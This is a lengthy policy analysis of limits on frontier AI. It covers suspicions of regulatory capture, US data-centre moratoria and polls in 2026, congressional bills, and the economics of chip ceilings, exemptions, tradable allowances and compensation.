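Sceptics think that the companies asking for rules expect to profit from them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But Karpf objects to letting Anthropic set the pace, because it was ahead of its competitors when Amodei proposed slowing down. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to capture its regulators.

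There are several reasons to take the suspicion seriously. A Semafor editor quoted by UA.News argues that a slowdown could bring profits sooner, because each new model costs much more than the last. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, and they rose 16 per cent on the day of the second essay. Investors evidently didn't treat the delay as a serious loss, although the company also joined a major share index that day. OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Competitors who agree among themselves to develop more slowly may be running a cartel, and a law requiring the slowdown would remove that problem.

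Export controls best fit the sceptical view that AI companies support limits that benefit them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei endorses all three chip bills. Anthropic rents huge numbers of chips and competes with Chinese developers, so keeping chips out of China could leave more for Anthropic and weaken its rivals, whether or not it improves safety.

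The argument is weaker for Amodei's proposed limits on models. They would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, and the leader would usually reach an ability threshold first. They could also cost a developer more than a training cap would. Under a cap, a company knows in advance that it isn't allowed to train the larger model, so it saves the development cost ($400 million in the earlier example). An agency that tests ability may block the model after the developer has spent that money. But an ability threshold would not loosen as training methods improve, so it may be better suited to its purpose.

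Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he opposes shielding compliant companies from lawsuits. A company that only wanted protection would be unlikely to ask for either. But a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress leaked in October. After critics attacked it, an Anthropic lobbyist promised changes, including to the section on whether federal law would override state law. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the accusation for a different reason. He thinks companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of public view, while the public is watching AI closely and mostly distrusts the industry.

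### Which predictions fit the record

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, behaved much as the theory of concentrated interests would predict. It led the fight against hardware rules and increased its lobbying roughly tenfold once those rules threatened its sales. As expected, companies that sell chips and companies that need them also split over the GAIN AI Act.

The theory was less accurate for training thresholds. It predicts that the few companies under a rule will oppose it together, but Anthropic accepted SB 1047 after amendments and endorsed SB 53. Investors and small companies that had no obligations under these bills opposed them, and employees often disagreed with their employers. Uncertainty probably explains part of this, since nobody knew how far later rules would extend to smaller companies or how much a company would gain from a reputation for safety.

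Money had the most influence while few people were paying attention. In 2025, when Nvidia had the president's support and little public scrutiny, it got a bill removed from the defence package. A year later, after a scandal and an election, it could not stop three bills. This fits what Wilson and Olson both expected to happen once an issue becomes national. The change may not last, because the companies will still employ lobbyists if public anger fades.

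The prediction that developers would accept a cap if it also applied to their rivals has been only partly tested. Anthropic and OpenAI now say they would accept something close to this, and OpenAI's interest in antitrust protection suggests that it has considered how such a cap would work in practice. But neither has faced a bill that sets a numerical cap. In California and New York, the provisions that could have stopped a release or punished a developer heavily were among the first removed.

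## Data-centre moratoria and public support for limits on hardware

While technology companies were weakening AI safety laws in California and New York, people across the United States were trying to stop the construction of data centres, which house AI chips. A data-centre moratorium is a temporary ban on approving or building new data centres in a given place. By late 2026, hundreds of American towns and counties had adopted a moratorium or a similar restriction, and New York had a statewide one. These measures are the closest real examples of limits on AI hardware, because the chips need buildings that supply power and cooling.

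### How a moratorium differs from a chip limit

Moratoria are based on electricity use rather than the number of chips. New York's covers sites of 50 megawatts or more. If an H100 needs about 1.25 kilowatts, including cooling and surrounding equipment, a 50-megawatt site can run 40,000 of them. At half their rated speed, those chips would complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months, so a developer could do such a run at a site just under the threshold. The MIRI draft's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents corresponds to about 20 kilowatts, which is 2,500 times lower than New York's.

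A moratorium usually doesn't apply to existing data centres. Their owners can replace old chips with faster ones, and chipmakers can sell the rest of their output to customers in other states or countries. Nvidia loses sales only if its customers start to run out of places to put chips.

Most moratoria are short, partly for legal reasons. A local government that banned data centres permanently would almost certainly lose in court for excluding a lawful use of land, according to The Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026). Councils therefore announce a pause while they write new rules. Denton, Texas, approved a 90-day moratorium on 1 December. But KGOU's *Central Oklahoma cities extend pause on data center development* (2026) reports that Oklahoma City extended its moratorium on sites above 75 megawatts to the end of 2027, after exempting two projects.

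Councils mostly cite electricity bills, water, noise and farmland as reasons for moratoria. Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* calls moratoria a blunt instrument and suggests that states could address many of these concerns in advance, for example by making developers disclose more and consult residents. Such measures could end a moratorium without reducing the number of chips.

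### What happened in 2026

New York's legislature acted first, passing a bill in June that would halt permits for data centres above 20 megawatts for one year and put them in a separate class for electricity prices (French, 2026, *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium*). Governor Kathy Hochul had said in May that a full moratorium was not under discussion, according to WAMC's *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself* (2026). On 14 July she ordered a looser moratorium, which pauses state environmental permits for up to a year, and then campaigned on it.

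New York's legislature had passed a stricter data-centre moratorium, but the bill had not yet reached the governor in early December, according to Dalban (2026) in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*. She had until the end of the year to sign or veto it. Maine's legislature had also passed a moratorium, but that state's governor vetoed it.

Texas matters far more to the supply of computing power. *New York’s Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses* (Getlen, 2026) gives figures from the research company Cleanview for large data centres in three states.

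| State | Operating, megawatts | Planned, megawatts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Texas | 7,036 | 98,633 |
| Virginia | 17,378 | 36,406 |
| New York | 205 | 9,797 |

The data centres planned in Texas alone would have room for about 79 million H100s, nearly four times the number of H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Developers often apply for several sites and build on one, so a moratorium would stop less construction than the planned totals imply.

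In September Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered environmental regulators to stop issuing data-centre permits until the state had audited its power grid. According to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, the state shut down its automatic permit system after an advocacy group found that it was still issuing some permits. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a moratorium on construction. She takes office in January 2027, so it is too early to know how strict her moratorium will be.

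Several other new governors made similar promises. Scripps News' *Voters elected governors to curb data centers* (2026) reports that Georgia's governor-elect wants a statewide pause, while Ohio's would let developers build only if they paid all their utility costs, used union labour and chose old industrial land. In New Mexico, Deb Haaland has promised to pause large new projects on her first day. Legislators there are drafting a moratorium of perhaps 18 months, and a few want an outright ban, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). Before the election, Oregon's governor asked the state's environmental regulator to pause permits, which DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* describes as a de facto moratorium.

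Georgetown Climate Center cites a count of more than 530 local laws that ban or restrict data centres as of August. Some are permanent restrictions, so the number of moratoria is lower. In November voters approved restrictions in 44 of the 45 local referendums with complete counts, according to Associated Press' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*. Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026) reports that eleven Ohio municipalities passed outright bans, which may soon test the lawyers' prediction.

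Loudoun County in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, has adopted a 12-month moratorium on new data-centre applications, backdated to 15 September, according to ServerNews' *Округ Лаудон в «Аллее дата-центров» ввёл годовой мораторий на подачу заявок*. The county will need several more months after the moratorium ends to work through the backlog.

### The bills in Congress

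Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a bill for a national moratorium on large AI data centres. According to Heffernan (2026), who attacks the bill in *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment*, it would bar anyone from building or upgrading an AI data centre above 20 megawatts until Congress had passed laws on AI safety, workers, electricity bills and the environment. It would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws.

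Those two additions would make the bill much closer to a chip stock limit than any state moratorium is. The ban on upgrades would stop owners of large sites from fitting faster chips in old buildings, and the export ban would stop chipmakers from sending those chips abroad instead, so Nvidia would have few legal customers for its newest products.

The bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence would also stop all training, modification and fine-tuning of systems trained with 10^25 FLOP or more until a new federal department issued safety rules. It is the closest thing to a training cap in Congress, and dozens of models already exceed its threshold. Heffernan counts 12 co-sponsors in the House for this bill and 20 for the moratorium, all of them Democrats. The superintelligence bill had not had a hearing when he wrote in November.

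Support for a national moratorium grew after the elections. The Republican senator Josh Hawley called for one, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). A group of leading and incoming House Democrats did the same on 17 November, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). They will still be short of the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate, and far short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a veto from President Trump.

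The law that did pass, a bipartisan act Trump signed on 3 December, speeds up federal permits for energy and infrastructure projects and limits who can sue to stop them. According to Associated Press' *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*, it also requires new data centres to plan to pay for the extra electricity demand they cause or build their own power supply.

### Jobs and tax revenue

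The main official estimate of data centres' economic value to a state comes from Virginia. In 2024 the legislature's audit commission, JLARC, estimated that the industry contributes 74,000 jobs, $5.5 billion of labour income and $9.1 billion of GDP a year. The GDP contribution is a little over 1 per cent of the state's output.

The estimate of 74,000 jobs includes construction workers and suppliers as well as people who work in data centres. JLARC found that most of the benefit comes from construction, and that a typical large data centre employs only about 50 people once it opens. A long moratorium would therefore remove many of these jobs within a few years, even if every existing data centre stayed open. But the estimate does not subtract the jobs that some of the electricians and builders would have found elsewhere, especially in 2026, when other construction companies were short of staff.

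Local tax revenue is easier to measure. Loudoun County expects $1.3 billion from data centres in its 2027 budget, or 40 per cent of its revenue, according to ServerNews. That is roughly $3,000 per resident. The moratorium limits how fast this revenue can grow but doesn't reduce it, because the data centres that pay it are already built or under construction.

States often give up part of the gain through tax breaks. Virginia's sales tax exemption saved data-centre companies $928 million in the 2023 financial year, according to JLARC, and Scripps News puts Ohio's incentives at $1.6 billion. A state can reasonably claim that a tax break brought in projects that would have gone elsewhere, but the country gains much less, since most of those projects would have been built in another state.

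Estimates of lost investment are weaker, and nobody seems to have measured the effect of New York's pause yet. Getlen quotes lawyers who expect developers to choose other states, because lenders dislike uncertainty and sites already wait years for a power connection. Their argument is plausible, but the waiting times Getlen cites are for power stations and batteries waiting to join the grid, so they are only indirect evidence about data centres. One of the lawyers also expects some developers to build at 49 megawatts, just below the limit, which would keep those projects and their taxes in New York.

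These local figures are a poor guide to the cost of a worldwide chip limit. They overstate it in one respect, because they count a job that moves from New York to Texas as a loss. But they leave out the AI services that people would have to do without, which made up most of the cost of a freeze in the earlier illustration.

### Electricity bills

The main economic argument on the other side is the price of electricity. An analyst at the property data company CoStar, quoted by Getlen, notes that the average American price stayed at 14 or 15 cents per kilowatt-hour for over a decade, then rose to nearly 20 cents in four or five years. He blames much of the rise on the cost of supplying data centres. The timing fits, but fuel prices and the replacement of old power lines have also pushed bills up, and a national average doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

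A Cornell University study in *Nature Energy* used a better method. According to CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium*, the researchers compared demand and new infrastructure on four large American grids between 2020 and 2025, using data on 4,000 existing and proposed data centres. They found that data centres raised wholesale prices, most where the grid was already under strain, and that poorer rural households bore a disproportionate share of the cost. Wholesale power is only part of a household's bill, so retail prices would have risen by a smaller percentage.

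JLARC expected Virginia's demand for power to double within ten years if nothing constrained it, mainly because of data centres. It estimated that this could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040, after inflation. A limit on hardware would spare people some of this expense, partly offsetting what they would lose through more expensive AI. A training cap would save much less electricity, because most of the same chips would keep running.

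### Who lobbied

The cloud companies work mainly through the Data Center Coalition, a trade association. It warned Loudoun's supervisors that a sudden policy change would cause uncertainty and lawsuits. After the elections, one of its officials told the Associated Press that communities with moratoria could miss out on tax revenue and payments from technology companies. Technology firms also strongly oppose New York's stricter bill, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026).

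The most powerful supporter of data centres is Trump, who said in August that any mayor or governor should want a large one for its jobs and taxes (Levy, 2026, *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm*). His administration has also promoted sites on federal land, partly to get round state and local opposition. At least a dozen Democrats in Congress now back bills to stop that, according to American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026).

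Construction unions have generally supported data centres, which give electricians and pipefitters years of work. Politicians who want restrictions seem anxious to keep these unions' support. Ohio's conditional moratorium requires union labour, and the moratorium in the national bill would last until Congress had guaranteed union jobs on future sites.

Utilities have mixed interests. A power company earns more by serving a huge new customer, but if that customer leaves, the company's other customers may have to pay for the new lines and power stations. Georgia's regulator responded in 2025 by letting Georgia Power set minimum bills for new customers above 100 megawatts. Some public utilities have joined the opposition. The Legal 500 describes a municipal authority that refused water and sewer service to new data centres at the unanimous request of the towns that run it.

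The opponents are unusually varied. Levy describes conservative ranchers and farmers working with left-leaning environmental groups, and several Native American nations in Oklahoma have their own moratoria. More than 500 organisations have joined the environmental group Food & Water Watch's call for a national moratorium, according to Common Dreams' *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium*. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres in 2026, and Democrats spent over three times as much as Republicans. That total is about 50 times what Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on federal lobbying in the third quarter.

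Companies have responded with concessions. Truthout reports that Amazon promised cleaner backup generators and more information about its water use, and that Google will stop asking officials to sign non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI published a list of commitments to the communities where it builds. These promises all concern a data centre's effect on its neighbours, and none would reduce the number of chips or slow the development of AI.

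### What the polls asked

The next table compares polls on data centres with polls on slowing AI. The polls include a survey of 1,000 adults from The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) and two polls from 2025. Gallup carried out one with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and security. The other came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence.

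| Pollster and date | Sample | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gallup, May 2026 | US adults | Data centres in the local area | 7 in 10 opposed |
| The Conversation, August 2026 | 1,000 adults | Data centres in the local area | 65% opposed |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | US voters | New data centres in the community | 85% of Democrats, 76% of independents and 55% of Republicans opposed |
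| NBC News exit poll, November 2026 | Midterm voters | A new data centre in the community | 76% opposed |
| ABC News, autumn 2026 | US adults | More data centres in the country, and in the community | 66% and 72% opposed |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | US voters | Whether safety or innovation matters more in AI | 79% chose safety |
| Gallup, April–May 2025 | 3,128 adults | Keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% chose the rules |
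| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 adults | When companies should develop superhuman AI | 64% chose never, or only once it is proven safe and controllable |

Large majorities support restrictions in polls about data centres and in polls about AI. But the data-centre questions are about a building, and most of the AI questions are about a general principle. None mentions a ceiling on FLOP or on the world's stock of chips, or the possibility that people might pay more for AI services. Support for general principles often falls when the question includes a price.

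The ABC News poll is the most useful for judging hardware limits, because respondents gave their views on data centres across the country as well as in their own community. Opposition to data centres nationally was only six points lower than opposition to local ones. If people objected only to having a data centre nearby, the difference should have been much larger. Some may worry about their electricity bills, which a distant data centre can also raise, but others appear to dislike the AI build-out as a whole. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed a local data centre, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one.

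People feel less strongly about the issue than these majorities suggest. In the NBC News poll, 23 per cent of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33 per cent called them a major factor. The Associated Press found that a similar share considered data centres crucial, well below the shares who called government corruption or the cost of living highly important.

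### Whether hardware limits are politically harder

The theory of diffuse interests predicts that chipmakers will fight a chip limit and that few people will organise to support one. The events of 2026 contradict the second prediction. The burdens of a data centre fall heavily on the people who live near it, who can hear the fans and see the effect on their electricity bills. These neighbours often know one another, and they elect a council that can refuse the permit. People who fear a dangerous training run have no comparable local body to appeal to. In the United States, hardware restrictions therefore have a popular movement behind them, while training caps have mainly had the support of researchers, campaigners and a few legislators.

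Support for local moratoria doesn't show that voters would accept a worldwide chip limit. Someone who blocks a data centre in Ohio keeps the quiet and the water, and still gets the same chatbot at the same price because the company builds elsewhere. Under a freeze on installed chips, that person would get the same quiet but pay more for AI or wait longer for it. Users have hardly seen these effects yet, because many of the sites that moratoria now block would have opened in 2028 or later, and the White House adviser Kevin Hassett expects local measures mostly to spare existing projects, according to UA.News' *Senator Sanders calls on US to impose moratorium on data centers*. If AI prices rise in 2028, users may not connect the increase with votes cast two years earlier.

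Companies may also be able to reduce much of the opposition by paying for it. Trump has asked them to pay a "dividend" to affected communities and claims that unpopular projects become popular once there is a deal, though Truthout notes that he gave no evidence. The new federal rule on power costs will partly test whether money settles the matter. If opposition fades where data centres visibly pay for their own electricity, the movement was mostly about bills and would do little to help anyone seeking a chip limit. If it persists, governments may have more public support for slowing AI than the theory predicts.

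Some politicians are already trying to extend the argument from data centres to AI itself. Casar called the revolt against them an "early tremor" of a much bigger political upheaval over AI. The day after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona put a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence at the top of her party's agenda.

### ControlAI's case against data-centre bans

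Some of the people most worried about advanced AI oppose these moratoria. ControlAI campaigns to prevent human extinction from superintelligence, but its 2026 essay *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, by Leahy and Alfour, argues that a ban on new data centres in the United States would weaken the country without stopping superintelligence.

Leahy and Alfour first argue that companies want powerful AI, and that new data centres are only one way to get it. If companies couldn't build, they would spend more on better training methods and run the resulting models in their existing data centres. Leahy and Alfour give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that may have cost $43,000 to train in 2019 and that somebody could now match for $73. The cost fell nearly 600-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year over seven years. Part of the fall comes from cheaper chips, so the example somewhat overstates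 how far better methods alone could replace new hardware.

Companies could also move abroad, for example to the United Arab Emirates, and Chinese developers would carry on. Leahy and Alfour therefore call a national ban unilateral disarmament. Computing power is useful for science, business and defence as well as for building superintelligence, so a country that gave it up alone would lose those benefits and could only hope that its rivals followed.

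They think, however, that a country would be right to ban superintelligence itself even if no other country did, because nobody could control it. They want an international agreement that bans it everywhere and regulates and monitors what is needed to build it, including computing power. The agreement would take effect only once enough countries had joined. They suggest that members could put export controls on a country that builds data centres above a certain level. So although they object to hardware limits that one country imposes on itself, they would accept some that apply to everyone.

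The argument works well against moratoria as a way to prevent superintelligence. It is less convincing as a case for banning superintelligence directly, because inspectors would still need something to measure before the dangerous system existed. The Sanders and Casar bill bans superintelligence by name, but the first part to take effect would be a pause defined in FLOP. Better training methods undermine a fixed FLOP threshold just as they undermine a ban on new data centres.

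Supporters can reply that moratoria are what voters can get now. A governor can stop permits by order and a town can stop them by vote, but neither can negotiate with China. Common Dreams published an article arguing that Democrats should support a data-centre moratorium and a ban on superintelligence together. On this view, a pause gives the public some bargaining power, because companies that need permits have a reason to accept rules they would otherwise fight.

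So far companies have offered to treat nearby communities better, which suggests that local moratoria are good at winning local concessions. The pressure may also weaken once established politicians adopt the cause. Micaela Lara Cadena, who proposed New Mexico's moratorium in July, told KRWG that colleagues who helped bring a huge data-centre project to the state now support a pause to "dilute" the rules that follow it.

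The national bill has a better chance of turning opposition to data centres into rules on AI, because its freeze would last until Congress required federal approval of AI products before release. Its export ban would make it harder for companies to move abroad, though it couldn't stop China from making its own chips. But the bill would impose most of the economic cost of a hardware limit on American users and companies, while developers could still train larger models on the chips already installed.

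## Exemptions, tradable allowances and compensation

When Oklahoma City extended its data-centre moratorium, it let two projects go ahead. An international limit would probably acquire exceptions too, along with rules about who may hold the permitted chips and who gets paid for giving them up. Under either a chip ceiling or a training cap, these exceptions and rules can shift much of the cost from one group to another.

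### Exemptions from a chip ceiling

Regulators can either count exempt chips toward the ceiling or leave them out. If they count them, exempt users get a reserved share and everyone else competes for the rest. If they leave them out, the total stock grows beyond the ceiling.

Either policy could exempt science without exempting much computing power. El Capitan, JUPITER, Frontier and Alps together have fewer than 100,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.6 per cent of the stock operating at the end of 2025. Medicine is harder to exempt because many hospitals and drug companies rent computing from cloud providers that serve other customers on the same chips. Regulators would have to exempt some of a chip's working hours rather than the whole chip.

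Reserving a small share of supply would hardly raise the price for other users. In the earlier price example, a unit of AI service cost 1.31 under the ceiling. If regulators set aside 10 per cent of the supply for medical users who make up 5 per cent of demand, the price for everyone else rises to 1.36. If they set aside 30 per cent for users who make up 15 per cent of demand, the price for everyone else rises to 1.49.

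Exempting small clusters protects hobbyists and small firms, but it gives large owners a reason to split up their clusters. Under the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, nobody has to declare a cluster of 16 H100-equivalents or fewer. Ten thousand such clusters would contain 160,000 H100-equivalents, and anyone who managed to link them could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about five months. The draft therefore forbids splitting a large cluster to escape the rule, networking exempt clusters together, or rotating chips between sites to defeat monitoring.

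### Replacement and growth

If owners had no right to replace worn-out chips, a freeze would slowly become a reduction. If chips last five years, maintaining a stock of 16 million H100-equivalents takes about 3.2 million new ones a year, a quarter of what factories added in 2025. Scher and colleagues point to the Washington Naval Treaty, whose members agreed to notify each other when they replaced their largest warships.

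A ceiling that rises each year changes the cost far more than a replacement rule does. The next table starts from a stock of 16 million H100-equivalents and assumes that it would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year.

| Growth of the ceiling | Ceiling after three years, millions | Share of the unrestricted stock it allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16 | 6% |
| 20 per cent a year | 28 | 11% |
| Doubling each year | 128 | 51% |
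| Fourfold each year | 1,024 | All of it |

Accounts of Plan A differ on how much growth it allows. Passages quoted from the plan give fourfold growth in production, while Rodriguez and Cox, in a podcast summary, describe a limit of one doubling a year. These figures may refer to different quantities. If both refer to chips, the market's recent growth falls between them, so only the lower limit would restrict buyers today.

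### Exceptions to a training cap

The MIRI draft allows two kinds of exception for work such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. The technical body may allow, under its supervision, a run above 10^24 FLOP that the draft would otherwise ban. It may also approve by default smaller runs that need approval.

Exempting narrow products is difficult because many of them start from a general model. Google built Med-PaLM, which answers medical questions, on PaLM, a general language model that took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Waymo's researchers built an experimental driving model, EMMA, on Google's general-purpose Gemini. If a developer could train a new PaLM under a medical exemption, it would have a general model above the cap, whatever it did with the model afterwards.

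A safer exemption would cover only models trained from the start on narrow data such as scans, protein sequences or driving video. Developers who wanted a medical chatbot could still adapt an existing general model within the draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP, so the cap would restrict them less than it might seem. But narrow data doesn't guarantee a harmless model, as with the protein and DNA models discussed earlier.

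Grace periods are riskier for training caps than for chip rules. In 120 days, the Colossus 2 site could complete a run of about 7.7 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly 17 times the training compute of Grok-3. A developer with that much notice could train the model the cap was meant to prevent. The MIRI draft gives governments 120 days to declare and move chips but includes no such delay for the training ban. Governments could instead let developers finish runs that began before a past cutoff date, or stop those runs and pay for the chip time.

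Scher and colleagues suggest staging the chip deadlines by data centre size. Data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents might have 10 days to comply, and those with more than 10,000 might have another 30. Staging would give small owners more time to prepare, but also more time to hide chips.

### What exemptions cost to police

An exemption is worth money, so companies will try to qualify for it. Suppose a permit to run one H100 costs $1 an hour. A company running 10,000 H100s around the clock would save $88 million a year by persuading regulators that its work was medical research. Even if the fine for lying were ten times the saving, lying would still be profitable on average if the chance of getting caught was below 10 per cent.

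Regulators can check size and location fairly easily. Purpose is much harder to check, because they need to know what a program does and who will use it, and simulation and AI training can look alike from outside. An exemption for one named weather computer is therefore easy to police, while an exemption for "beneficial research" could require experts to read thousands of applications. The MIRI draft puts the burden of proof on the developer by having members assume that anyone who exceeds the training limits without approval is trying to build superintelligence.

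Lobbyists can also ask for exemptions, which are less conspicuous than repeal. When Congress created a market in sulphur dioxide permits in 1990, it included many special rules that gave extra permits to particular states and kinds of power station. Because the total was fixed, most of those favours reduced what other permit holders received. Exemptions on top of a chip ceiling would not be offset in this way, so each one would weaken the limit.

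### Tradable allowances for two users

With tradable allowances, a government issues permits up to the ceiling and lets holders sell them. Suppose the permits cover 100 H100-hours, and a drug company and an advertising company could each use all 100. After paying for the chips, the drug company gains $8 from each hour and the advertising company gains $3. They would trade at any permit price between $3 and $8, and this example uses $5.

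| First holder of the permits | Drug company's gain | Advertising company's gain | Government revenue | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half each, no trade allowed | $400 | $150 | $0 | $550 |
| Half each, trade allowed | $550 | $250 | $0 | $800 |
| All to the advertising company, trade allowed | $300 | $500 | $0 | $800 |
| All to the drug company | $800 | $0 | $0 | $800 |
| Government sells all at $5 | $300 | $0 | $500 | $800 |

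Whenever the companies can trade permits, the drug company uses all 100 hours and the total gain is $800. The initial allocation affects only who receives the $500 of scarcity rent. If the advertising company gets the permits, it gains $500 by selling them and does no computing.

The market measures value by what people will pay. If a charity clinic had $3 to spend on a permit and an advertiser had $8, trading would move the chips to the advertiser. An exemption for the clinic would correct this but add chips outside the ceiling. Giving the clinic free permits, or money to buy them, would also correct it while keeping its chips within the ceiling.

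### Who receives the scarcity rent

As calculated earlier, each $1 an hour of scarcity rent adds up to about $140 billion a year. Free permits would give most of it to the five largest owners. If governments instead auctioned the permits at $1 an hour and shared the money equally, everyone in the world would get about $17 a year.

Governments could also compromise by giving free permits for existing chips and auctioning permits for additional chips. If the ceiling rose 20 per cent a year, the auction would raise about $28 billion in the first year. Newcomers could enter the market by buying permits, and current owners would have less reason to oppose the plan.

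Plan A relies on auctions. In its scenario, the United States has a cap of 80 million robots in 2032, and permits cost around $200,000 each. The permits would be worth $16 trillion in total, or about $46,000 per American, close to the scenario's $45,000 citizens' dividend for that year. The dividend depends on an enormous AI boom. Rodriguez and Cox report that only 8 per cent of Americans in the scenario still have jobs by 2036 or 2037, so most people would need the money.

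*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares permits of this kind to a tax on capital that pays for a basic income. In its model of a future where machines can do every valuable task better than people, chips and robots become the main bottleneck, and nearly all income goes to their owners. A tax on AI software or tokens would gradually stop mattering, because software's share of income falls towards zero.

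In that extreme case, the variance of people's incomes (a measure of inequality) is proportional to (1 − t)², where t is the tax rate on capital income. A 50% tax would therefore cut the variance to a quarter of its untaxed level. A permit auction would reduce inequality less, because it would capture only the scarcity rent. The model leaves out market power and gives no forecasts. Growiec and colleagues warn that owners would move their capital abroad unless countries cooperated, but capital flight is less of a problem for a ceiling that already covers most of the world.

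### A proposal to cap inference

A cap-and-trade proposal published in January 2026 is the most formal treatment of tradable AI allowances, but its aim is to save energy and help smaller companies. It is almost the reverse of a training cap, since it would limit only the power that large AI companies use each year for inference. Training is exempt because a cap on all computation might hurt research.

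Companies would receive free allowances equal to their past output multiplied by an efficiency benchmark and an adjustment factor. They could sell spare allowances or save them for later years. One weakness is that output here means computation, so a company could get more allowances next time by computing more now.

The model behind the proposal describes one company choosing how much computation, x, to use. More computation improves its results, with diminishing returns that depend on a number k, and each unit costs a. The company chooses the x that makes x^(−k) + a·x as small as possible:

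x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

If each unit also requires an allowance with a market price of b, the company chooses

x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))

The second amount is always smaller. With k = 1 and both a and b equal to 0.01, computation falls by 29 per cent, from 10 units to about 7.1.

The result follows from assuming that allowances have a price. The formula for x doesn't contain the size of the cap, and the model doesn't require the number of allowances sold to equal the number bought. If regulators issued more allowances than companies wanted, the price would fall to zero and companies wouldn't reduce their computation at all.

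The proposal also claims that a company can end up better off, which is true if it has enough free allowances to sell. In the same example, a company that used to need 10 units gains if it receives more than about 8.3. But not every company can be a net seller. If all were identical and each received the 7.1 units it would use, none would trade and each would be slightly worse off. The proposal's graphs plot these formulas for different values of a, b and the allowance. They don't use data from any AI company, so they can't show how large the saving would be in practice.

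### Evidence from pollution permits

Permit markets for air pollution provide better evidence. American power stations began trading sulphur dioxide permits in 1995. Curtis Carlson and colleagues estimated in 2000 that trading could eventually save $700 million to $800 million a year compared with a uniform emissions standard. They also found that companies missed much of the possible saving in the first two years. Cheaper low-sulphur coal and better equipment had also reduced costs, so trading explains only part of the programme's low cost.

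The European Union's carbon market shows how free allocation creates windfall profits. When it opened in 2005, governments gave power companies most of their permits free. The companies still raised electricity prices, because burning coal used up permits they could otherwise have sold. Jos Sijm, Karsten Neuhoff and Yihsu Chen estimated in 2006 that companies in Germany and the Netherlands passed on 60 to 100 per cent of the permits' value to customers. Since 2013 most power companies have had to buy their permits.

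Cloud companies would have the same incentive. A provider given free chip permits would charge customers roughly what it would have charged if it had bought them at auction, and keep the money it saved. Free permits would therefore do little to keep prices down for people who use AI, even if companies presented them as a way to do so.

For the first three years of the European carbon market, governments issued more permits than companies needed, and by 2007 the price had fallen almost to zero. If a chip ceiling rose fourfold a year, the price of chip permits would probably also be close to zero today.

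A handful of companies own most AI chips, whereas the European carbon market covers thousands of sites. A large owner might therefore keep spare chip permits so that a rival couldn't buy them. Regulators could limit how many permits one company may hold, or take back any that it leaves unused.

Limits on holdings would also stop trade from undermining the chip ceiling. The highest bidder for a chip may well be a frontier developer, as Anthropic's costly data-centre deal in 2026 suggests. Unrestricted trade would reduce the ceiling's economic cost partly by moving chips from ordinary users to the companies whose work the ceiling is meant to slow.

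Trading allowances works even less well under a training cap. If developers could buy each other's unused allowances, one developer could combine several into a single enormous run. Governments could instead auction a small number of licences for runs above the cap, but each licence would allow a run of the kind the cap is meant to prevent.

### What the Takings Clause might require

The Takings Clause of the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Scher and colleagues mention it in one sentence, as a possible legal route for moving American chips into monitored sites, but don't estimate the cost. Since their draft leaves large data centres in private hands, compensation would mainly go to the owners of smaller clusters that have to move. If the government bought 2 per cent of the 2025 chip stock at $31,000 per H100-equivalent,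 it would pay about $10 billion.

American courts treat seizing property very differently from restricting its use. If the government seized chips, it would normally owe their market value. Courts usually exclude lost profits and any price increase that the government's own programme caused. An owner whose chips doubled in value because of a freeze might therefore receive only their earlier price.

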